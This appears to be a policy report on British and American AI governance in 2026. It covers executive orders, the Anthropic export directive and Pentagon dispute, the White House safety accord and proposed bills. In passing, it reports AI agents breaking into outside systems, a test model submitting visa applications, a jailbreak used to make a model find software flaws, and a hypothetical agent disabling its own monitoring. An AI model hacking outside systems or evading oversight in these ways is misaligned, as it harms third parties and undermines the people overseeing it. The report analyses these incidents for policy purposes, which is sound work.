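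The incidents may have had less to do with this than their timing suggests. In the statement his office issued on 30 November, Burnham cited AISI's advice, his talks with AI companies and a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which investigators think AI tools enabled. He did not mention Hugging Face or Medicare.

The other reading is that officials see a new kind of hacking and are responding as they would to any other. Most of Burnham's domestic measures support this. He ordered an investigation of the attack on the pensions department and a review of every department's cyber defences, and he promised to pass a bill requiring providers of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. His most striking statistic was about misuse. He said organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

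Treating the incidents as breaches has advantages. A hospital needs its records back whether the intruder was a person or an AI agent, and the same repairs often keep both out. Dhar and Sedoc argue that hard guarantees about how AI systems will behave are practically impossible, so governments should put guardrails on how people use them and on the consequences. Treating an incident as a breach also spares officials from deciding what a model was trying to do.

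This approach fixes the security gap when the problem is the model. After an ordinary breach, engineers close the gap and the police look for the thief. When a company's own agent breaks in, the cause is in the model, and every other copy may behave the same way when it finds a different gap. AISI's directors accept much the same premise as Dhar and Sedoc, that nobody can guarantee a model's behaviour, but they see it as a reason to worry about building much more capable models.

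The response to an incident without an outside victim would help to show whether officials are planning for loss of control or only for security breaches. Suppose an agent disables its monitoring inside a developer's own network, and staff stop it before it reaches anyone else. Officials who think in terms of breaches would have little to investigate, since no outsider has lost anything, while those who fear loss of control would treat it as one of the most important events of the year. If investigators of a break-in by an agent ask only for a list of the stolen files and the flaws that let it in, they are handling a breach. They are planning for loss of control if they also want the developer to find out why the model did it and to test other models for the same behaviour.

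Two documents should give earlier evidence. The first is AISI's proposals for international standards, due before the G20 meets in Miami on 14 and 15 December, which could include a test of whether operators can interrupt a model that is pursuing a goal. The second is the White House task force's report, due by about February 2027. If the task force's advisers use the chapter on "model control" to discuss only theft, access and legal liability, the American government will still be planning mainly for threats from enemies rather than for loss of control.

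## Whether a policy of dominance can hold back a dangerous model

Research grants and voluntary tests cost the American AI industry very little. Withholding a finished American model costs its developer revenue and may help a Chinese competitor, so it is a much harder test of whether a government that pursues dominance still takes hazards seriously. In June 2026, the Trump administration held back an American model for 18 days. Three months earlier, it had blacklisted the model's developer for limiting how the armed forces could use its models.

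### The Mythos debate

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting it. Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners and more than 40 other organisations so that they could repair their software before criminals had similar tools.

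Officials could hardly call this risk speculative, because engineers were already fixing the flaws. Two months earlier in New Delhi, Kratsios had complained about a focus on "speculative risks", but this was a "demonstrable" risk of the kind that Lutnick had told CAISI to look for.

Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, describes a contest between the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies over who should test models. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, suggested a licensing system like the one for new drugs, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media. Meanwhile, the White House reportedly stopped Anthropic from giving Mythos to more companies. It did not scrutinise OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as closely, although that model was almost as capable.

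Trump's supporters were divided too. His former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other loyalists urged him to test and approve powerful models before release. In a poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such rules, 87% wanted the government to be able to block a model that threatened national security.

### The order Trump postponed

Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May. Under the draft, developers could voluntarily give national security agencies their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated their support. The White House called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already flying in.

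David Sacks had phoned the president that morning, although he had left his White House post in March. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies build competing models, also spoke to Trump, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Sacks feared that voluntary tests would turn into licensing in practice, and that a later president could make them compulsory. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that. As critics of the race had predicted, the pursuit of dominance became a reason to reject even a voluntary precaution.

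The objection had some merit. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that companies had recently released six models within three months, so a 90-day test could create a queue. A company that took part would also reach the market later than one that refused, though this delay is easier to defend because taking part was voluntary. On 26 May, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that without a settled process, the White House would respond to the next serious threat with whatever it could "cook up in short order", and within three weeks it did.

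### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June without ceremony, Fortune (2026) reported. It cut the maximum period of government access from 90 days to 30. The Federal Register published the five-section text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

In Section 1, Trump attributes the American lead in AI partly to his refusal to burden developers with regulation. He then concedes that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations" and promises a cybersecurity effort that will strengthen both security and "global AI dominance".

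Section 2, on defence, gave agencies 30 days to begin strengthening military and civilian networks. The Treasury was to form a clearinghouse with AI companies to find software flaws, confirm them and coordinate repairs. Officials were also to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools.

Section 3 deals with the models. Within 60 days, officials had to develop a classified benchmark for cyber abilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that decision after consulting others, including the national cyber director and the president's science adviser. Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which a company can:

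- ask whether a model it is developing is covered;
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners";
- work with officials to choose those partners, who get the model early to help protect critical infrastructure.

Suppose a company wants to give its new model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 October. It could let the NSA examine the model during September. The banks and power companies would then use the model to find and repair flaws before the public could buy it. But the order sets no minimum time for those repairs and gives officials no instructions in case the NSA finds something alarming on the last day.

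Trump also ruled out using Section 3 to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But this promise covers only that section. In Section 5 he left agencies' other legal powers intact, and Lutnick used one of them ten days later. In Section 4 he told prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers.

| | Order 14110 (Biden, 2023) | Order 14409 (Trump, 2026) |
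|---|---|---|
| Dangers that define the models | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; evasion of human control | Cyberattacks |
| Threshold in practice | Public, based on computing power | Classified, based on cyber ability |
| Duty on companies | Report on training, security and test results | None |
| What the government gets | The company's reports | The model itself, if the company agrees |
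| Power to stop a release | None | None |

Biden's order was much broader and had legal force. Trump's is better in that officials who can use a model learn more than officials who read its developer's report, and a test of ability measures danger more directly than a count of computing operations. But a company has to ask the government whether it has passed Trump's threshold, while it could work out for itself whether it had passed Biden's. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the review could miss dangers if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short.

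### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. The public version, Fable 5, has safeguards that pass questions about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release.

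Three days later, Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The rule applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening.

Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story published in Dawn. A report from Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud supplier, prompted him to act. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, and used it to make Fable 5 identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The administration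 maintained that Anthropic had not responded seriously to Amazon's concerns.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow, that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them. The company argued that applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

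More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, supported Lutnick. Defense One's *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order* quotes her post: "Some things are simply more important than revenue cycles."

### Whether using a model is an export

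*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains why the directive was legally new. Lutnick based it on a 2018 law about emerging technologies and a regulation about foreign military intelligence. Officials had earlier proposed controls on model weights, but he treated the model itself as controlled technology.

He also treated using the model over the internet as an export. When an engineer in Toronto types a question to Fable 5, only the answer crosses the border, and the weights stay on a server. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that such remote access to software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let the department control remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked that power.

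The regulation on military intelligence applies to particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported capabilities gave a factual basis for the fear of foreign intelligence services, but it found no precedent for so broad a rule. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

### The terms of release

On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, and he could change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later he lifted the controls on Fable 5, and customers around the world regained access on 1 July.

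In return, Anthropic agreed to look actively for security risks, report malicious activity and work with officials on standards for future models, Frenkel and Swanson reported. Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. The law firm Spencer Fane noted that his letter set no criteria for reimposing the controls and did not entitle Anthropic to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

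Anthropic also trained a new safeguard that, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. The safety gain may have been small, because every other model Anthropic tried, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic also said that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own findings weakened the case for the directive. CAISI was under orders not to publish evaluations, so the public has only Anthropic's account.

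On 26 June, OpenAI too limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners at the administration's request, as Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic's limits

In their earlier dispute, the administration made the opposite complaint, that Anthropic was holding too much back. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Their contracts prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop the two limits. He argued that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance, and that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons on its own.

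On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Biden had used the same act to make developers report on dangerous models. When Amodei refused again, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing business with the company. The formal designation as a supply-chain risk followed on 3 March. It was the first applied to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

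Hegseth's position had a reasonable basis, because voters can remove a government that misuses weapons but can't remove a software supplier. His under secretary, Emil Michael, also claimed that Anthropic expected officers to phone for permission when they needed an exception, which would be unworkable in a battle. But the Pentagon could have addressed both concerns by buying another model.

Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts, because Hegseth had used two different laws:

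| Date in 2026 | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court in California | Temporarily blocked the measures |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court in Washington | Refused to suspend the designation during the case |
| 27 August | Federal district court in California | Ruled for Anthropic on most claims |
| 25 September | Federal appeals court in Washington | Upheld the designation by 2 to 1 |

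In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The law she applied concerns adversaries who might sabotage military systems. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and Anthropic showed that it could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon was running it. Lin also quoted an email Michael sent the day after the designation, telling Amodei they were "very close" to a contract.

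The Washington court was considering the other law, and its majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November Morse thought the full court would probably agree to do so (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

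Even then, the administration was divided over Anthropic. On 2 September Lutnick said, "We trust Anthropic," in an interview for Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). The next day, MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was still defending its risk designation of the company in Washington.

This dispute matters for safety because a developer usually knows a model's weaknesses better than its customers do. If a company can lose its other customers by refusing a use for which it considers the model unreliable, it has a reason not to disclose its doubts.

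### Safety, control or improvisation

If the June directive was a return to safety, officials should have acted on a model's danger regardless of who made or used it. They partly did so when they stopped an American product, even though this hurt American customers, and then asked a second American company to hold back. Vance had proposed nothing like this in Paris. But the letter restricted people by nationality, so if Anthropic had been able to check passports, American criminals could have kept using Fable 5 while harmless foreign users lost access.

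Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) quotes Gary Tan, a portfolio manager at Allspring Global Investments, who thought the government was treating frontier models as "strategic assets". His view explains both the fear of Chinese and Russian intelligence and the lists of approved users. It also links the two disputes with Anthropic, in which officials objected in March to what the company withheld and in June to what it released. Both times, they wanted the government to decide who could use the company's models and for what.

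However, a government guarding a strategic asset would not have let customers worldwide have Fable 5 back after 18 days, or spent the previous months approving advanced chips for China. The nationality rule is also weaker evidence than it seems that the government was guarding one, because Lutnick needed a power he could use at once, and export law applies only to foreigners.

Improvisation explains more of the details. Within about three weeks, Trump postponed a voluntary test because it might slow American companies, then signed a shorter version, and his commerce secretary then restricted a model the government had reportedly cleared. Officials learned of the problem from another company and, according to Anthropic, gave Anthropic only verbal evidence of it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) contrasts the directive with the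 administration's earlier "hands off" approach to exports of AI models and finds it unclear why Anthropic was singled out.

Still, officials most likely improvised because they sincerely feared AI-enabled cyberattacks, had no procedure for acting on that fear, and used the most readily available law. A policy of dominance can therefore hold back a dangerous model, at least briefly and when foreign adversaries might exploit it. Suspending a model's release, as in June, costs a company sales, but most of its research can continue. Officials have not yet faced the harder decision of whether to stop a dangerous training project if that would let China catch up.

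### Hazards outside the order

Order 14409 covers only one of the dangers that Biden's order listed, hacking. A model that could guide a novice through making a biological virus but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model, because the NSA's threshold doesn't cover biological risks. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) lists biological weapons among officials' fears, and CAISI can test models for this danger under its voluntary agreements.

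Loss of control is missing too. That June, Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, wrote to Bessent, Hegseth and Cairncross about AI systems that could automate much of AI research, warning that experts doubted whether people could keep them under control. But the order's 30 days of access lead up to a release, so they would never begin if a company used such a system only in its own laboratory. The agents that broke into Hugging Face a month later were still in testing.

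Open-weight models are another gap in the policy. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 because customers reached it through servers, but a letter from Lutnick could not recall weights that had already been published. Officials would have to act before release, and the order gives them no power to do so.

### What a consistent rule would need

Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in June that the government must be able to block a model in extraordinary cases, but by clear rules and "without favor". A rule of that kind would need at least these parts:

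- **Published criteria.** Officials would name the dangers and the level of ability that triggers action, and keep only the test questions secret.
- **Equal coverage.** The same criteria would apply to every developer, to biological weapons and loss of control as well as hacking, and to powerful models that companies use only internally.
- **Written evidence.** Officials would show what the model can do and compare it with models already on sale.
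- **A time limit.** They could suspend a model at once in an emergency, but the suspension would lapse within days unless they justified it, and the company could appeal.

Anthropic has proposed judging the evidence by scoring a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily people can find it. Anthropic says Amazon's technique would have scored low on the first two.

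That comparison is sensible, but it also suits Anthropic. If each new model is allowed to be slightly more dangerous than the last, the accepted level of danger rises with every release. The criteria would therefore also need a fixed limit, such as the ability to break unaided into a well-defended network.

Such a rule would be a form of licensing, so Sacks's objection applies to it in full. It would take up companies' time and cost the government money, although a high threshold would spare most small firms. But the alternative is no longer a free market. In June, both Anthropic and OpenAI needed official approval to sell a model, and neither could read the standard in advance. The draft that senators were negotiating in September would at least put the power to block a model into law.

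The same rule should distinguish choosing a supplier from punishing one. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes. A company that considers its model too unreliable for a weapon could then lose the contract for that weapon without losing the rest of its business.

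## Whether voluntary and secret checks are enough

At the end of 2026, neither British law nor American federal law required a company to let anyone test a frontier model before releasing it. Both governments relied on companies to agree to testing. The Trump administration also kept its testing rules secret, so outsiders could not tell exactly what a company was agreeing to.

### The August framework

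Executive Order 14409 gave officials 60 days from 2 June to design a voluntary framework for testing models before release. They finished it in August, but CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had not published it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models the framework covers, who may read it, or whether it stops companies from sharing their models with foreign governments.

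The order is public, and its framework does not require companies to do anything. They can choose whether to ask if a model passes the classified threshold for hacking and whether to give the government access.

Officials have an obvious reason to hide the questions in a hacking test, but their reason for hiding the rules for taking part is less clear. A start-up that finds its new model is unusually good at breaking into computers would have to ask the NSA whether the model is covered, possibly without knowing what taking part would involve.

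### The accord and its deadlines

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the signatories promised to build.

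The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed to some on 3 December, when they met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates from a White House statement.

| Layer | What the company promised in September | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks; make sure models do not hack into systems or use them in unintended ways | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
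| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Have an independent outsider assess whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive the reports and see that problems are fixed | "Aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

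The accord is broader than Executive Order 14409, which covers only hacking risks from models that are nearly ready for release. The signatories also agreed to watch for biological and chemical risks, and to start monitoring during training. A system that a company uses only for its own research would therefore come under the accord but not the order. The promise about unintended access is in effect a promise about loss of control. The signatories made it after several companies had reported agents breaking into outside systems.

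The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies understood that "they have to self-police" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The text leaves open the possibility that the four steps will later become law. Amodei called the accord only "a start", whereas David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll conducted from 17 to 20 September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*).

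The auditors are the most promising part of the accord, but their work would lack important features of a financial audit. An accountant checks a company's books against standards that someone else has written, and investors read the result. Under the accord, each company sets its own minimum standards, and the auditor reports to the company's board. The deadline for hiring the auditor is a month before the deadline for the standards. That could be useful if the auditor helps write them, but it would then be judging rules it had helped to draft. Stan notes that the accord sets no date for the audit itself, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

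The wording of the controls leaves another gap. The companies agreed to monitor the alignment of their models "around critical areas", in the words of a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Nobody has fully defined those areas yet, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the news site Semafor.

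A second internal team may add little if a company's managers ignore the first. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, staff had seen the danger but lacked someone with the power to act on it. Independent directors who hear from the safety staff and the auditors could fill that role, so the board committee may be the most valuable of the four layers. Its deadline is also the least binding, since the companies will only "aim" to meet it.

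The dates still improve the accord. Semafor said the December meeting "adds heft" to it, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Reporters can now ask each company on 1 January whether it has an auditor, and any without one will have to explain why. But the roadmap is the only item on the White House's list that the companies agreed to announce.

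### The Super Intelligence Force

The task force that set these dates is called the Super Intelligence Force. According to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026), its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson are vice chairs.

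The Force adopted a charter on 15 October that gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the accord. Michael is to build a system for laboratories to report breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems early. Stan (2026) also reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

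That week its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports, inadequate fixes or "a failure to take responsibility". But the Force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting, and it has made no rule against reporting late. The warning still has some weight because its members run departments that buy AI, license its export or can call a supplier a security risk.

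Michael was the Pentagon's negotiator in its dispute with Anthropic, which was still in court that autumn. Anthropic's engineers would now be reporting their failures early to a system he designed. Any company in that position might wonder whether its reports would later be used against it in court. Aviation regulators often address this problem by promising not to punish pilots who report their own honest mistakes. A similar promise would probably do more to encourage reporting than another warning.

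### The case for consent and secrecy

Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance spoke on 29 September in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Three good arguments support his preference.

The first is speed. Officials finished the framework about two months after the order was signed, and the companies went from an undated pledge to a set of deadlines in about the same time. Under one of the bills now before Congress, most measures would not take effect until 18 months after it passed. AISI found early in 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks AI can complete was doubling in under five months. At one doubling every five months, the tasks would become about twelve times as long in 18 months, and a test written into the statute could be useless by the time it applied.

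Companies may also share more when they are not legally required to share anything. AISI's most informative tests in 2026 used models with their cyber safeguards switched off, which OpenAI could have refused to provide. A company under a legal duty may ask its lawyers to work out the least it must share. This is a drawback of compulsion, although a law could set a minimum and leave companies free to do more.

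A published hacking test would show attackers which techniques work, and developers could train a model to fail it or to score just below the threshold. These are strong reasons to classify the questions and perhaps the exact threshold, but not the rule on how long the government may keep a model or the list of dangers it looks for.

Speed and cooperation were good reasons to start with voluntary checks, but they are weaker reasons to rely on voluntary checks alone, because companies are least likely to agree to a test when they have the most to lose from it. For example, a developer a month ahead of its rivals has a strong incentive to skip testing a model that might fail.

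### De facto licensing

Conner calls the American arrangement a "de facto AI model licensing system". Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) took much the same view in December in *The strongest AI bills yet*, part of a weekly review of AI policy. They described a bill that would require official approval for each release as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach".

The label makes sense because in June Lutnick used an export control to cut off two Anthropic models, and OpenAI limited a release at the administration's request. Since then, companies invited to have a model tested have known that a letter may follow if they decline. They can still refuse, but most companies with a product to sell would rather not risk the consequences.

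An ordinary licensing system burdens applicants, but they can read the criteria, receive a decision with reasons, and appeal. American developers now carry some of that burden without these protections. The public also benefits less than it would from licensing, because officials see only the models that companies bring to them or that someone complains about. Both opponents of licensing and people who want more of it therefore have reason to object to the present system, and a published framework would partly address each group's objections.

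The word "licensing" overstates how settled the practice is. The administration is known to have held back the models of only two companies, and both cases arose before the framework existed. Outsiders can't check whether the framework has since run smoothly, with companies handing over models for a few weeks and getting them back. If it has, "licensing" would be too strong a word.

### One agency as author and judge

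Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the NSA both helps set the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. Mingyan Liu calls this "a concentration of authority with no outside validation" in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Liu worries about mistakes as much as abuse. A benchmark that is too easy will flag harmless models, and one that leaves out an important kind of attack will miss dangerous ones. Unless outside experts can see the test, nobody is well placed to notice either mistake.

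Liu proposes two changes:

- The Defense Department would appoint outside assessors from the research centres it already funds, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They would stand between the developers and the agencies, which would keep the final decision.
- NIST would publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get a covered model early to protect critical infrastructure. At present there are no public criteria, so a water company cannot tell whether it qualifies or why another one was chosen.

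The second proposal would cost little and reveal no secrets. One strength of the first is that these centres have cleared staff and secure buildings and do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. Liu concedes that adding another assessor would take time and resources, but considers this manageable.

Her assessors would be less independent of the government, however. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose and pay the people who check the NSA's work. They would probably catch technical errors. But the NSA breaks into foreign networks for intelligence and could use a model that is good at this, which might bias its judgement. A judge or a congressional committee with security clearance would be better placed than the assessors to deal with any such bias.

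### Britain's measures of 12 October

British ministers were more open about their plans, but most of the plans were still at an early stage. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) sets out the package that Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, announced on 12 October:

- The government would use frontier AI more widely to defend its own systems. Two pilots had already helped to find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses.
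- It would "explore" strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect essential services, such as hospitals and utilities, from new AI risks.
- It would look at how organisations could identify and report near misses.
- AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre would work out how to respond to a serious incident involving AI agents, which might spread faster and further than the emergencies governments usually plan for.
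- It would support AI verification, which means checking developers' claims about how they built and tested a system.

Only the first of these was a decision to act immediately. The rest were promises to study a question or give details later, and none required developers to do anything.

The package nevertheless lists loss of control, "where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight", among the risks the bill might cover. Ministers had warned of this risk before, but here they linked it to a bill already going through Parliament.

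The bill is poorly suited to this reporting duty because it mainly covers the organisations that run essential services and their suppliers. A hospital might have to report that an AI agent had broken into its records, but the agent's developer could be in California. No British hospital would see a near miss in which engineers stopped an agent before it got out of the laboratory. Unless ministers extend the duty to developers, Britain would learn mostly about failures that affected it.

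Narayan told developers directly, "If you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." Sixteen companies, including OpenAI and Google, had promised almost exactly this in Seoul in 2024. Narayan also said that the government would "legislate wherever necessary", but the October announcement did not give AISI the power to demand a model or ministers the power to stop one.

### AISI's dependence on American companies

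AISI still has no power to make a company share an unreleased model. Since most of the strongest models come from the United States, it depends on a few American firms for access.

If developers refused to give AISI early access, it could still buy access after release. But it would lose the chance to warn anyone beforehand, and it would have to test the model with its safeguards on, which reveals much less about what someone could do after getting past them. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, so AISI can study those without permission. In the worst case, the British government would know more about models that are some months behind than about those at the frontier.

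Companies benefit from cooperating. AISI's testers have found dozens of weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards, which the companies could then repair, and good relations with a G7 government help a company sell in that country. OpenAI has also put £5.6 million into AISI's alignment fund. The money supports worthwhile research, but it gives British officials another reason to avoid a quarrel with the company.

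Access can be brief. AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra for four days in November before its release, while the American order lets the US government have a covered model for up to 30 days. Four days were enough to run attacks on a simulated network, because many copies of a model can work at once, but watching novices attempt laboratory work with a model's help takes weeks.

AISI may need Washington's goodwill as well. In October the Cabinet Office described AISI's latest evaluations as "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government", which suggests that American officials helped arrange them, though the release gives no details of their role.

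American rules could limit what companies share. On its face, Lutnick's directive in June applied even to scientists who work for the British government, and he reserved the right to bring its controls back. The August framework might also limit what companies share, so Conner's question about foreign governments is important to Britain.

Some evidence suggests that it does not shut AISI out. OpenAI gave the institute its model in November, about three months after officials finished the framework. The two countries' intelligence services also work together closely, and the National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart. But OpenAI's sharing one model does not give AISI a right to future ones. An American official who wanted to pressure London over trade or online speech could delay the next model, and ministers would have no legal recourse.

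### A British regulator

On 18 November a House of Commons report, *Guardrails for growth: AI safety and security*, proposed a regulator with the power to stop models. This would go much further than anything in Narayan's package.

Such a regulator could require companies to let its scientists test a model before selling it in Britain, so AISI would no longer have to ask for access as a favour. Britain already regulates medicines this way, although most of the companies that make them are foreign.

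The regulator's power would stop at the border, however. It could keep a model off the British market but could not stop a company from training the model in the United States or using it internally there. An agent that escaped from an American laboratory could attack a British hospital whether or not the model was on sale in Britain. The regulator would also have to consider whether a company might launch late in Britain or not at all, as some have done in the EU. Britain is a smaller market than the EU, so a developer would lose fewer sales if its model were excluded.

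The measures Burnham announced twelve days later focused on cyber defence and on principles for the G20 countries to agree. An international agreement could cover model training in other countries, which a national regulator cannot, but only if the United States joined it. National regulation and an international agreement would work better together, because a government that already requires tests has more to offer in a negotiation than one that relies on voluntary ones.

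### Bills in Congress

By early December, members of Congress had proposed three bills that would make American checks compulsory. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, although the draft that Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released in June would have frozen those laws for three years. The table is based on the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

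| | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Senator Adam Schiff | Representative Lori Trahan |
| Who tests | Government evaluators working inside companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Main requirement | Models must meet government safety standards before a company uses or releases them | Government approval before release | Evaluation, without binding federal safety standards |
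| Limits on the pace of development | Yes | No | No |

The verification organisations in two of the bills resemble the external auditors in the accord. A company that hires a serious auditor this December would already have part of what those bills require, so supporters of legislation have a practical reason to take the accord seriously. The main difference is that an auditor under the bills would work within a system that could stop a release.

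Hashim considers the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would apply to models that a company uses only internally, which Executive Order 14409 leaves out. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so a company whose agent broke into a stranger's computers would have to pay for the damage. This liability would give managers a financial reason to listen to a warning from their own staff, which a deadline in the accord would not.

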